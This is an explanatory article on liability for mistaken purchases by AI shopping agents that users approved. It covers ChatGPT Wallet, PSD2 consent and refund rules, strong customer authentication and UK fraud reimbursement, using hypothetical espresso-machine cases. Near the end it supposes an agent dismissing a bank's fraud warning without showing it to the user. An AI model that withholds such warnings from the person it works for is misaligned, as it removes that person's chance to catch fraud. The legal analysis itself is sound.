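# Who bears liability when a user approves a mistaken AI agent transaction

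## What happens when an AI agent asks a user to approve a purchase?

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that takes steps for a user, such as comparing products, filling a basket and preparing a payment. Many of the shopping agents available in late 2026 ask the user to approve a purchase before paying. If the user approves a mistaken purchase, the loss may fall on the user, the bank that issued the card, the shop or the company that supplies the agent. Payment law, card-network rules, contract law and product liability all help determine who bears it. Nearly all of these rules were written when the person paying had also chosen the goods.

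The approval step matches what shoppers currently say they want. Mastercard surveyed 26,000 people in 16 countries and found that 85% were open to an AI agent helping them shop, but far fewer were willing to let it complete the purchase.

### The parties and the path of the money

Lawyers usually count three parties to a payment (consumer, payment provider and merchant), and an AI agent adds a fourth, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*. A card purchase involves more, because the user and the merchant each have a payment provider. The *issuer* is the bank or payment firm that gave the user the card. The *acquirer* is the bank or payment firm that receives card payments for the merchant. The *card network*, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between them and writes rules that both must follow. The *agent provider* is the company that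 supplies the AI agent to the user. The agent itself owns nothing and cannot pay damages, so a claim over its mistake has to be made against a person or company.

One example is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, after winding down an earlier feature called Instant Checkout the same year (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases*, 2026). The wallet works inside "dots", OpenAI's personal AI agents, which keep working between chats. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's real card details and that requires a security check for every purchase.

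After adding a card, a one-time step, the user starts a purchase by giving the agent an instruction in the chat. The agent looks for the goods, prepares an order and presents an approval screen. The user reviews the items, the total and the selected card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. That approval creates a record of the purchase the user authorised the agent to make, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The card network supplies a payment token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, only after this approval. The token works in the merchant's existing checkout, and the charge goes to the user's real card, according to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026).

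From here the payment runs much like any other online card payment. The merchant sends the token and the amount to its acquirer, the acquirer passes them to the network, the network matches the token to the real card, and the issuer accepts or declines. Later the merchant submits the final amount, which is normally the amount the issuer accepted but can differ. The issuer pays the acquirer through the network, the acquirer credits the merchant after taking its fees, and the issuer puts the charge on the user's account or statement.

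The issuer sees a merchant's name, an amount and a token, but usually no description of the goods. The merchant sees the order but not the conversation that led to it. Of all the companies involved, the agent provider is best placed to compare what the user asked for with what the agent put on the screen. It also has the least to do with the goods or the money afterwards. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that merchants keep control of pricing, delivery, returns and customer service, and that OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now.

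Visa and OpenAI had described a similar split when they announced their partnership in June 2026. OpenAI would enable agents to browse, evaluate options and make purchases, while Visa would manage authorisation and watch for fraud, Quartz (2026) reported. Card firms use "authorisation" here to mean accepting a charge when the merchant submits it. The meaning that matters for liability is the one in payment law, which is the payer's consent to the payment.

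At launch the wallet was open only to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, a plan that starts at $100 a month, who were at least 18 and held an eligible US-issued card. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that OpenAI opened it to US subscribers of the $20 Plus plan on 2 December and that users still approve every purchase. The same day, OpenAI extended dots, but not the wallet, to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), so the wallet has not yet had to comply with European payment law.

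### Four things in one click

A user can approve a purchase in a second or two by tapping "approve" and glancing at the phone's camera. Doing so combines four things that the law, or common sense, would treat as separate.

*Authentication* checks that the person approving the purchase is the account holder, for example with Face ID. European law requires two independent proofs of identity for most electronic payments (strong customer authentication). A successful check is good evidence of who held the phone, but no evidence that the person read the screen.

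*Authorisation* is the payer's consent to a particular payment. The second Payment Services Directive of 2015 (PSD2), the EU law now in force, requires this consent for a payment to count as authorised, according to a summary by the law firm Ashurst. A person can pass authentication without consenting to the payment that follows, for instance when the merchant takes more than the amount shown on the screen.

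*Agreement to the purchase contract* is a promise to the merchant, whereas consent to the payment is given to the payment provider. The agreement covers terms such as the model, the delivery date and the right of return. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user deals directly with the business, so the click that releases the payment also commits the user to the sale. The buyer may later have grounds to undo the sale without disputing consent to the payment with the bank.

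The evidence of *what the user wanted* is mostly the instruction, plus whatever the user took for granted and never typed. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, gives the example of a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) argues that payment systems can verify authority to spend but not authority to judge.

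Card disputes show the same gap. Jack Forestell of Visa said the network would handle disputes over agent purchases by asking, as usual, whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant handled it properly. Global News reported that he conceded things might change where both answers are yes and something still goes wrong. Wagman's holiday may be such a case, and so are many ordinary shopping mistakes, depending on what "intend" covers. A user who approved flights for the wrong weekend intended to buy those flights, but also intended to travel on a different weekend.

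The wallet's record is strong evidence of authentication and of consent to the amount if it shows what the user reviewed (the items, the total and the card). How much it proves about the contract depends on how fully the screen described the item. It is weak and possibly misleading evidence of what the user wanted, because it includes the user's last click but not the original request, which is in the chat history. Some payment protocols try to fill this gap with a signed mandate, a cryptographic record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

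### Maya's espresso machine

In a hypothetical example, Maya lives in the euro area and asks her AI agent for a 220-volt espresso machine under €400. The agent prepares an order, and her phone shows an approval screen much like the one in ChatGPT Wallet. We can compare four versions of what happens next.

| Case | What the approval screen shows | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | The shop, a 110-volt espresso machine, €380 | Maya approves in three seconds, and the 110-volt machine arrives |
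| B | The shop, "espresso machine", €380 | Maya approves, and the same 110-volt machine arrives |
| C | The right machine, €380 | Maya approves €380, and the merchant takes €430 |
| D | What looks like the right machine from a real shop, €380 | The shop is a fake that has deceived the agent; Maya approves, the €380 goes to the fraudster, and nothing arrives |

In Cases A and B the machine is useless to Maya. At about twice its rated voltage, a heating element gives off about four times the heat it was designed for, so plugging the machine in would probably destroy it. The agent makes the same mistake in both cases and Maya loses the same amount, but the screen is different. She could have caught the error in Case A by reading one line, while in Case B she would have had to leave the screen and look up the product, which is roughly the work she had given the agent. Anyone who thinks Maya should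 bear the loss in A because she approved the purchase has to decide whether the same reasoning applies in B.

Case C differs because the error came after Maya approved the purchase. The agent found the right machine, the screen was accurate, and she may have read all of it. She accepted a price of €380, but the merchant charged €430, which also exceeded her €400 limit. She did not consent to the extra €50. Whether her consent still covers the first €380 is a legal question, and the answer may differ between jurisdictions.

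In Case D, by contrast, the payment matches the approval exactly. Maya meant to pay €380 to the payee on the screen, and that payee received it. Both she and the agent were wrong about who the payee was. One could blame her for not recognising a fake shop, but she may never have visited its website, because browsing was the agent's job.

Authentication succeeds in all four cases in the table, but Maya never gets what she wanted on the terms she set. Consent to the payment plainly fails only in Case C, so a lawyer who looks only at the payment will tend to see a problem only there. The contract appears sound in Case A, is open to argument in Case B, and is more or less fictitious in Case D, because the fraudster never meant to sell anything.

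### Approving each purchase, or approving in advance

All four cases assume that the agent asks about each purchase. A user can instead approve a standing instruction once, and the agent then acts on it, perhaps many times. In *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the law firm Ashfords gives the example of telling an agent to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. Nobody then confirms the individual invoices. In its July 2026 consultation on payment services, the British government asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for payments by AI agents.

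Wallets already let users approve each purchase or set limits in advance. Link, the wallet of the payments company Stripe, notifies the user of each spending request and waits for approval. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says the company plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without asking. According to Fortune (2026), users of PayBox, a wallet that the crypto-payments firm MoonPay launched in July 2026 for use with Claude and ChatGPT, can cap purchases at, for example, $100 or ask for a notification before each one.

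OpenAI expects to move the same way. It said users will eventually be able to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting spending limits, purchase categories or time periods, and to pre-approve those purchases with biometric checks and clear records of authorisation (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Forestell said users might get there by approving a thousand agent purchases in a row, after which the agent offers to stop checking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Wagman thinks approval of each purchase will not and should not last, because an agent that needs it every time is only a faster checkout button.

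A standing instruction probably leaves the user worse off in practice, since it removes the last chance to catch a mistake, but it is less clear that it leaves her worse off on liability. Suppose Maya had told the agent to buy a 220-volt machine under €400 as soon as it found one, and it bought the 110-volt model. She would never have approved that machine, so her instruction would be the only statement of what she allowed, and the purchase would fall outside it. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons sees the core issue with agent payments as when a payment exceeds the authority that the payer gave. If Maya had approved the purchase herself, the other side could easily reply that she saw the order and said yes.

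However, the advantage depends on what the standing approval records. OpenAI's example limits cover amounts, categories and periods. A €380 espresso machine falls within a €400 limit and the category "kitchen appliances", whatever its voltage. If the approval recorded only those limits, Maya would have approved the purchase in advance without seeing it, and she would be in a weaker position than in Case B.

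### Out of pocket first, and recovering later

Who bears the loss involves two questions that often have different answers: who loses the money initially, and what that party can then recover and from whom.

In Case A, once the card payment has settled, the merchant has its money and Maya has a €380 charge and a machine she cannot use. If nobody acts, the loss stays with her. She might ask the issuer for a refund, return the machine to the merchant, or claim against the agent provider. If the issuer refunds her, it takes on the loss and will try to recover the payment from the merchant's side through the card network's chargeback procedure. The merchant may have a contract that lets it pass the cost to somebody else.

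In the United States, a credit cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The issuer must investigate and credit the account, but in practice the merchant bears the loss, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). If the complaint is that the agent acted outside its authority, Goodwin adds, a large merchant can shift the risk by contract to the platform that handles agent payments. A small merchant is less likely to have the bargaining power to do this, so the same mistake could leave it with a larger loss.

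In Britain, when a fraudster tricks a customer into a bank transfer and the refund rules apply, a rule set in advance makes the sending and receiving payment firms share the cost equally, up to a cap of £85,000, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The rule does not cover card payments, so Maya's position in Case D could depend on whether the agent paid the fake shop by card or by transfer, a choice she may not have noticed on the screen.

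Wagman slightly overstates the gap in writing that no rule today decides who should bear the loss when an agent spends within its limit but against its user's wishes. Many rules exist, though they were drafted with other disputes in mind, and if none of them shifts the loss, it stays with whoever bore it first. That default matters a great deal for a sum like €380, because few people will sue a software company over an espresso machine. Whoever is out of pocket after the refund request and the chargeback will usually stay that way.

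## Does clicking approve make a payment authorised under European law?

Clicking approve usually makes a payment authorised. A European bank must refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, normally by the end of the next business day, so a user who regrets an agent's purchase has good reason to try the bank first. But under PSD2, authorising a payment means consenting to send an amount of money to a payee. A user who approves €380 to a named shop has therefore normally authorised the payment, even if the agent chose the wrong item.

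PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, separates the payment from the purchase. It defines a payment transaction as paying in, moving or taking out money, regardless of what the payer and payee may owe each other. According to its recitals (the numbered explanations before the articles), the payer and payee should settle disputes about the underlying deal between themselves, unless national law or the bank's contract provides for reimbursement.

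PSD2 is a directive, so each EU country has written it into national law. Countries may depart from it on only a few points, and banks may not contract out of it to the user's disadvantage. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 follow the same scheme, with a limit of £35 instead of €50, so a British court would consider much the same questions.

### From consent to refund

Under Article 64, the payer must consent in the form agreed with the payment provider, such as a PIN at a terminal or a tap in the bank's app. The article does not require the payer to have read the screen or understood the purchase.

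The "agreed form" requirement may leave a gap for agents. If a bank's terms recognise only approvals in the bank's own app, a tap in an agent provider's wallet might not count as consent, even though the user meant to approve the payment. A court may be unsympathetic to a customer who tapped "approve" and later objects that the approval was not in the agreed form. An issuer that supplies tokens to a wallet has presumably updated its terms to cover such approvals, but a bank that has never considered the matter is in a weaker position.

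The payer can also consent through the merchant, or through a *payment initiation service provider*, a licensed firm that starts payments from an account held at another bank. One consent can cover a series of payments. The payer can withdraw it, which makes any later payment in the series unauthorised. Article 64 has no rule for a withdrawal sent only to software, so a user who cancels a standing instruction in a chat with the agent would be wise to tell the bank too.

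Article 69 requires the user to follow the terms for using the card or app, take all reasonable steps to keep security credentials safe, and report loss, theft or unauthorised use without undue delay. To claim a refund under Article 71, the user must notify the bank without undue delay after becoming aware of the payment, and no later than 13 months after the debit. Someone who notices a wrong charge in March and complains in December may therefore be too late, even though 13 months have not passed.

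If the user denies having authorised the payment, Article 72 puts the burden of proof on the payment provider. It must show that it authenticated the payment, recorded it correctly and booked it to the account, and that no technical fault or other deficiency in its service played a part. Even then, the provider's record that somebody used the card or app is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. A log entry showing a successful face scan is therefore good evidence for the provider, but a court can ask for more.

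This helps people who deny approving a payment much more than it helps Maya in Case A, who tapped the button herself and would have to admit it. The agent's choice of a 110-volt machine is also not a deficiency in the bank's service, at least when another company supplies the agent. Maya would have a better argument if the bank supplied the agent as part of its payment service.

For an unauthorised payment, Article 73 requires the payer's bank to refund the amount immediately, and no later than the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. It must also restore the account to the state it would have been in without the payment, including the date from which interest runs. The bank can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority. In practice, a bank that believes its customer consented will refuse,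 and the customer will have to complain. The bank then has 15 business days to answer, or 35 in exceptional cases, and must tell the customer about an independent dispute-resolution body. For a dispute over €380, that body is a more realistic option than a court.

### When carelessness counts

Some of the loss from an unauthorised payment can still fall on the payer, under Article 74. After the loss, theft or misappropriation of a card or other payment instrument, the payer may have to bear up to €50. The payer owes nothing if the loss or theft was impossible to detect before the payment, or if an employee, agent or branch of the payment provider caused the loss. ("Agent" here means a person or company acting for a payment firm, so a shopping agent's mistake does not qualify.)

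The payer bears the whole loss, without the €50 limit, if they acted fraudulently or broke the Article 69 duties intentionally or with gross negligence. The recitals describe gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness", such as keeping credentials next to the card in a form that anyone can read. The bank has to supply the evidence, national law governs how to weigh it, and contract terms that shift the burden of proof towards the consumer are void.

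Gross negligence matters only once a payment is unauthorised, and it concerns the duties to protect and properly use the payment instrument. In Case A, Maya approved in three seconds with "110-volt" in front of her, which looks careless. But she loses her claim against the bank because she consented, regardless of how carefully she read. In Case B she did nothing careless, and the payment is still authorised.

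Under Article 74, the payer also bears no loss if their bank does not require strong customer authentication (SCA), unless the payer committed fraud. This protection applies even if the payer was grossly negligent. A merchant or its acquirer that fails to accept SCA must compensate the payer's bank. Because Article 74 covers unauthorised payments, a missing check does not make a payment refundable if the user wanted to make it.

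### What the authentication code covers

Article 97 requires SCA when a payer goes into an account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. For remote payments the check must include dynamic linking to a specific amount and a specific payee. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). For an online purchase they work roughly as follows:

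1. The payment provider makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The payer supplies at least two independent proofs of identity from different categories: something only the user knows (a password), something only the user possesses (a phone), or something the user is (a face or fingerprint).
3. These proofs generate an authentication code for that amount and that payee. The code works only once.
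4. The payment provider accepts the code only if the amount and the payee are still those to which the payer agreed.
5. Any change to either one invalidates the code.

The payment provider must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen against tampering throughout the process.

In Maya's case, the code would contain the €380 price and the shop, but not the voltage. If the price rose by one cent after her approval, the code would fail, but it would still work if the shop replaced the right machine with a wrong one at the same price. The rule is meant to stop criminals from intercepting a payment and redirecting it, and amount and payee are the right things to protect for that purpose. An agent that picks the wrong product changes neither, so the payment can be correctly authenticated even though the purchase is wrong.

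An agent adds a second difficulty because the user may see two screens or only one. The agent provider's approval screen lists the goods, while the issuer's own check may show only the shop and the amount. If the issuer uses the agent provider's screen for both purposes, it still has a legal duty to ensure that the amount and payee shown are correct. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, discuss such "delegated authentication", in which a merchant or other third party applies SCA, in their account of the coming EU rules. Delegation makes purchases smoother, but the issuer then relies on a screen that another company designed.

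### May the agent hold the credentials?

The definition of SCA makes it hard for an agent to lawfully enter the password and complete the second check without involving its user. A password is supposed to be something *only* the user knows, so it no longer meets the definition once the agent knows it too. The same applies to a device that only the user is supposed to possess. An issuer must also make sure that nobody except the user can access the credentials.

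Licensed payment initiation firms have a limited exception. They may transmit a customer's credentials through safe channels and rely on the bank's authentication procedure. But Article 66 forbids them to hold the customer's funds, store sensitive payment data, or change "the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction". A bank's terms cannot prohibit its customers from using such a firm.

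An agent provider whose software starts bank transfers at a user's request comes close to the definition of payment initiation, and may well need this licence. The licence would affect liability, because a licensed firm must carry insurance or a similar guarantee and reimburse the bank for any unauthorised payment for which it is responsible. It must also prove that its own part of the process worked. An unlicensed agent provider has neither these duties nor the right to handle credentials.

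A user who gives a banking password to such a provider's agent has probably broken the bank's terms, and perhaps also breached the duty to keep credentials safe. Whether this is gross negligence would depend on the facts and on national law. Pasting a PIN into a chat window is fairly close to the recitals' example of keeping credentials beside the card. Storing a password in a well-known company's encrypted vault seems less careless, though I doubt every bank would agree. If the agent then made a payment the user never authorised, a finding of gross negligence could make the user liable for the whole loss instead of none of it.

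Token-based wallets, such as ChatGPT Wallet, mostly avoid this problem, but they require a person to be present for every purchase.

### Paying without a fresh check

Dynamic linking is hard to apply to the standing instruction "buy a 220-volt machine under €400 as soon as you find one". When Maya gives it, nobody knows the payee or the exact amount, so a code can't be linked to them. The nearest option in the European Commission's standards is a batch, where one code can cover several remote payments if it is specific to their total amount and to the specified payees. Maya could approve a basket from four named shops in one go, but not a purchase from whichever shop turns out to be cheapest.

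An agent therefore needs an exemption from SCA to pay on its own. The standards contain several, all of which allow the payment provider to skip SCA but do not require it to.

| Exemption | Main conditions | Use for a shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted beneficiaries | The payer has put the payee on a list held by the bank, using SCA | Repeat purchases from a favourite shop |
| Recurring transactions | Same amount and same payee each time; SCA for the first | Fixed subscriptions |
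| Low value | Up to €30, and either no more than €100 in total or no more than five payments since the last SCA | Small purchases, with regular interruptions |
| Transaction risk analysis | Low fraud rate, an amount below a threshold, and no warning signs in a real-time check | Larger purchases, if the bank is comfortable |

The exemption for trusted beneficiaries is the broadest of these because it has no limit on the amount. If Maya had put a large online marketplace on her list, her agent could in principle buy anything there without a new check, as long as her bank allowed it. But the agent could not add a newly discovered shop by itself, because every change to the list requires SCA.

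Risk analysis could cover a €380 purchase, but only if the payment provider's fraud rate is low enough to qualify for the highest threshold, €500. The bank must also look for unusual spending, unusual information about the payer's device or software, and an abnormal location. An agent that shops from a data centre at four in the morning could easily trigger all three checks, at least until banks learn to recognise legitimate agents.

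An exemption from strong customer authentication (SCA) removes the authentication step, but the payer must still consent to the payment. If consent was missing and the payer's bank did not require SCA, the payer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. The wording of Article 74 does not distinguish between a bank that used a lawful exemption and one that forgot the check. Banks therefore have a financial reason to be wary of letting agents pay unattended.

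### Is an agent's purchase merchant-initiated?

A *merchant-initiated transaction* is a card payment that the merchant starts under an earlier agreement, without the payer taking part at the time, such as a gym's monthly membership charge. PSD2 does not define the term. The practice relies on Article 97, which requires SCA when the *payer* initiates a payment, so a payment that the merchant initiates can go through without it. If agent purchases counted as merchant-initiated, a user could approve once and the agent could then make purchases for months.

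PSD2 allows a payment to be initiated by the payer, someone acting on the payer's behalf, or the payee. An agent that buys what its user requested seems to be in the second group, which weighs against labelling its purchases as merchant-initiated. But in a card payment, the merchant always sends the request to its bank, regardless of who decided to buy. Because PSD2 does not define "merchant-initiated", a payment firm has some room to try applying that label to agent purchases.

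The EU Payment Services Regulation is due to narrow that room. Parliament's economic committee backed the negotiated text by 50 votes to 2 in May (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it as its first-reading position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), which draws on the Council's voting records. The Italian wire report *Ue*, from Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, covered the adoption the same day.

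The committee approved the text again on 1 December, and Parliament's file lists the final plenary vote for 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). That article dates the Council's adoption to 5 November, which is probably a mistake. As of 5 December 2026, the regulation is not yet law. Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, or roughly the end of 2028 if Parliament approves it this month. Until then, PSD2 governs.

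Article 3(67) of the Council's position defines merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). Berryman (2026), who works in payment authentication, argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that a purchase by an AI agent at the customer's request does not meet this definition. Berryman's first point is that a customer who tells an agent "buy me this" triggers the payment, so the merchant did not initiate it.

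Berryman next considers the mandate, the payer's standing permission, which by definition the payer must give to the payee as part of an agreement between them. A user of a shopping agent typically gives permission to the agent instead, and may have no agreement with the shop until the moment of purchase. Article 91(2) also lifts SCA only for payments that happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". On Berryman's reading, the user could still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself, with SCA at the start if the user sets it up remotely and the payment provider is involved.

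The point about the mandate seems more robust. If an agent watches prices for six weeks and buys while its user is asleep, it is less obvious that the user triggered the payment or was involved in it at the time, but the user still gave permission to the agent rather than to the shop. 3-D Secure, the card industry's system for authenticating online payments, has a code that can mark an agent's purchase as one started by the merchant's side. But as Berryman points out, the code only records what the sender calls the payment, so it does not help to classify it.

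An agent provider could get around this argument by buying the goods itself and reselling them to the user. It would then be the payee, and the user's standing mandate would go to the right party. This would mean fewer checks but more liability, because the provider would also have a seller's obligations when the machine has the wrong voltage.

Zammit and Savona report that, for purchases outside these routes, the new regulation keeps multi-factor authentication and clarifies exemptions, including those for trusted beneficiaries, low-value payments and risk analysis. According to PwC Legal, it will also cover certain technical service providers for the first time. Some companies behind agent wallets may be among them.

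Customers will also be able to set a maximum for each payment method, per transaction or per period, and the bank may not change it on its own, The Portugal Brief reports. If a customer raises the limit by app or phone, the higher limit takes effect after a delay, which is four hours by default. PSD2 only lets banks and customers agree on spending limits. The change could help people who use agents, because a limit set at the bank, unlike one given in a chat, still works when the agent has misunderstood its instructions.

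### Maya's cases, on authorisation alone

Case A is authorised because Maya consented to pay this shop €380, and the shop received €380. I know of no serious argument to the contrary under Article 64. Case B is also authorised, even though the screen did not mention the voltage, because the amount and payee were exactly as she approved. She might be right that she never agreed to buy *this* machine, but that is an objection to the sale rather than the payment.

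In Case C, Maya approved €380 but the merchant took €430, so at least €50 is unauthorised. Lawyers can disagree about the other €380. Article 73 provides for a refund of "the amount of the unauthorised payment transaction". Read literally, this means the bank owes her the full €430, because there was only one transaction, for €430, and she never consented to it. The opposing view is that a full refund would be too much, because she did agree to pay this shop €380 and has received the machine. I think the literal reading fits the text better, but it would help her little in practice because she would still owe the shop the agreed price.

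The authentication rules also help her, because a code for €380 cannot authenticate a payment of €430. If the issuer accepted the old code for the higher amount, it will struggle to show that it authenticated the €430 payment.

Case D is harder. Maya approved a €380 payment to the payee on the screen, but that payee was a fraudster. Most banks would call the payment authorised because she consented in the agreed form. Her lawyer would reply that consent obtained by deception is not real consent, and could point out that Maya intended to pay a shop, while PSD2 defines the payee as the "intended recipient" of the funds.

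National governments also argued over this boundary in 2024, when the presidency of the Council of the European Union made the definition of an authorised payment central to its talks on fraud. The eventual text favours the banks' reading. It gives consumers a special refund right when a fraudster poses as their own bank, but a payment to someone posing as a relative or a courier remains authorised under the general rules, as The Portugal Brief explains. This special right would hardly be necessary if deception always made a payment unauthorised. Case D is therefore probably authorised, and any refund has to come from the separate rules for payments the customer approved.

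The answer changes if the agent showed Maya a well-known retailer but the payment request named an unfamiliar company, which received the money. She would have consented only to paying the retailer. Dynamic linking is meant to prevent this mismatch, and her claim to a refund would be strong unless the unfamiliar name was just the retailer's legal name.

Lawyers probably disagree most about standing instructions. If the agent buys the 110-volt model unasked, the purchase is outside Maya's instruction, but the payment may still be within it. On one view, the agent is a tool, like a browser, and any payment it sends within the limits agreed with the bank has her consent. On the other view, the agent has only the permission she gave it, and any payment beyond that is unauthorised. This second view is closer to Malcolm Dowden's focus on payments that exceed the payer's authority.

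Whether she consented to the payment may depend on which part of her instruction the agent broke. If she had said "only from this shop" or "no more than €400" and the agent ignored it, the error concerns the payee or the amount, and she can plausibly say she never consented to that payment. The voltage is a feature of the goods, so a bank that never saw the chat has a good case for treating the payment as authorised. But if she didn't click to approve that particular order, the bank would have to prove her consent some other way.

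## When must a bank refund a payment the customer did approve?

A bank in the EU or Britain rarely has to refund a payment that its customer authorised. The main exceptions cover charges far above what the customer could expect, errors by the bank, some kinds of fraud and, in Britain, credit-card purchases where the seller misled the buyer or broke the contract. If an AI agent buys the wrong machine by mistake, usually none of these exceptions applies.

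A customer who approved a payment has no general right to an immediate refund and must find a specific rule that applies. For unauthorised payments, the EU's highest court ruled in October 2026 that a bank must refund the customer immediately, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, and may only claim the money back later (Court of Justice, *Payment services*, 2026).

### Charges of an unknown amount

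Article 76 of PSD2 lets a payer reclaim from the bank some authorised payments initiated by or through the payee, such as card payments and direct debits. The payer qualifies only if they did not approve an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending, their contract with the bank and the circumstances. A typical example is a surprisingly large fuel charge that a car-rental firm later adds to a customer's card.

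Article 77 gives the payer eight weeks from the debit to ask for a refund. The bank then has ten business days to refund the full amount or explain its refusal, and it can ask the payer to prove that both conditions hold. For euro direct debits, the payer can get a refund within the eight weeks without meeting either condition.

Article 76 doesn't require fraud, so it can cover an agent's mistake about the amount. Suppose Maya gives her agent a standing instruction to reorder coffee, and it misreads the pack size and spends €900 instead of her usual €30. She may have a claim because she never approved an exact amount and her past orders show what she expected to pay. If the agent had shown her the €900 total and she had approved it, she would have no claim under this article.

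A spending limit could weaken her claim, because a bank could argue that someone who allows €1,000 a month should expect a €900 order. Banks can also exclude this right by contract for some payments that the customer approved directly with the bank. Article 76 does not cover the espresso machine, because the price was as expected and only the voltage was wrong.

### Wrong account numbers and bank errors

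Under Article 88, a bank has executed a transfer correctly if it sent the money to the account number the customer provided, even if that account belongs to somebody else. The payer's bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, and the recipient's bank must cooperate. If the banks can't recover it, the payer can ask in writing for the information needed to sue the recipient. An agent could cause such a misdirected payment by copying an account number from an outdated invoice. A single mistyped digit is less risky because the check digits in an IBAN, the international account number, would expose it.

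Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the IBAN before sending a euro transfer. The Portugal Brief reports that the Bank of Portugal's service ran this check on 404 million payments in its first year. The EU Payment Services Regulation will extend the check to all other transfers, but not until 27 months after it enters into force, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026).

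A bank must refund the payer if it fails to check the payee's details properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result. But if the check finds a mismatch, the bank only warns the customer, who takes the risk of going ahead anyway. When an agent makes the payment, the warning might reach the software but never appear on the screen where the customer approves it.

The new regulation also adds a rule for licensed payment initiation firms. If such a firm supplies the wrong account number, the payer can claim a refund from the bank, which can then recover the money from the firm if the firm is liable. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains this rule in the text that negotiators agreed in April 2026. An agent provider with this licence could therefore have to pay for its agent's mistake.

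Article 89 of PSD2 makes banks liable for their own errors, such as sending the wrong amount or losing a transfer. The payer's bank must refund the money unless it can prove that the payee's bank received the payment on time. Ashfords gives the example of an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. Article 89 would not cover the second payment, because the bank received two valid orders and carried out both. The user would have to ask the supplier to return it.

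### When a fraudster persuades the payer

In *authorised push payment fraud*, a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. No provision in PSD2 makes the payment provider liable for this, as van Praag, Steennot, Eidsand Kjørven and colleagues explain in *Authorized Push Payment Fraud* (2025). In some EU countries, the victim can sue the bank but must show that it had a duty under national law to monitor the account, should have noticed a suspicious payment and failed to act. Customers hardly ever win these cases, according to the paper.

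English common law gives customers little more protection. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to transfer £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that Barclays should have recognised the signs of fraud and held the payments back. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, because a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's clear instruction promptly, whether or not the payment is wise, but let her pursue a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

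Earlier judgments had required banks to stop payments that looked fraudulent, but in those cases someone acting for the customer, such as a director stealing from a company, gave the instruction. A bank with reason to suspect the director also has reason to doubt that the company authorised the payment. Mrs Philipp gave the instructions herself, so the bank had no such doubt.

A user who taps "approve" is in much the same position as Mrs Philipp. A user whose AI agent sends a payment under a standing instruction has a slightly better argument. She could compare the agent to the dishonest director and say that the bank should have checked with her before paying if it had signs that someone had hijacked the software. To accept this, a court would have to extend a rule about people to software, which is not a legal agent.

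### The British reimbursement scheme

A compulsory refund scheme, launched by the Payment Systems Regulator on 7 October 2024, now covers much of this fraud in Britain. It applies to transfers between UK accounts through Faster Payments, which carries most online transfers, and CHAPS, which people mainly use for large sums such as house purchases. Consumers, very small businesses and small charities can claim. The scheme excludes international transfers, so it would not have helped Mrs Philipp.

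The victim has 13 months from the last payment to claim. The sending firm must normally reimburse the victim within five business days, but can take up to 35 if it needs more information. It may deduct an excess of up to £100, and reimbursement is capped at £85,000 per claim. Because the receiving firm pays half, it has a reason to keep criminals from opening accounts.

The scheme also sets a *standard of caution*. Customers should take account of specific warnings from their bank or the authorities, report the fraud promptly, answer reasonable requests for information and agree to a police report. A firm can refuse a claim on this ground only if it proves that the customer failed to meet the standard through gross negligence. Neither the standard nor the excess applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves from the fraud.

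An AI agent complicates the first of these duties. If the agent dismissed a bank's warning without showing it to the user, the user did not ignore it, though the bank might argue that letting software handle such warnings was careless. Gross negligence is a high standard, and the user's conduct probably would not meet it unless she had told the agent to click past every warning.

The regulator's early figures show that firms returned nearly 90% of the money lost in the cases the scheme covers. That share does not include fraud by card or international transfer.

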